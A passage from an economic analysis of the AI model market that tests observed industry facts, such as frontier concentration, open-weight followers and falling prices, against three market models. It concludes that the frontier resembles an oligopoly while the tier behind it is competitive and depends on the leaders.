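| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached the frontier against Google | Fits only an early stage | Fits | Fits |
| Three or four US developers at the frontier while the market grew many times over | Does not fit so far | Fits well | Fits poorly |
| Start-ups sold their teams to larger companies | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
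| Many open-weight developers some months behind | Fits poorly | Fits, if they serve a separate segment | Fits well |
| Price of a fixed score falls about 13-fold a year | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Customers pay several times more for the best models | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Large early losses | Fits a race to tip | Fits heavy spending on quality | Fits, if investors are optimistic |
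| Applications use several models at once | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |

No single row is decisive, and the rows on prices and losses barely distinguish the three. The second and fourth rows distinguish them best, and they describe different parts of the market. At the frontier, few firms have stayed in contention, and the cost of competing has risen with sales, which fits an oligopoly. Behind the frontier, companies in several countries enter with far less compute, and one new entrant can cut a competitor's value by a third in a few days.

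The two parts are connected, however, because developers behind the frontier learn from the leaders' methods and their models' answers, while the leaders must stay ahead of them to justify their prices. If the frontier shrank to one developer that kept its best model private, the followers would lose much of what makes them cheap.
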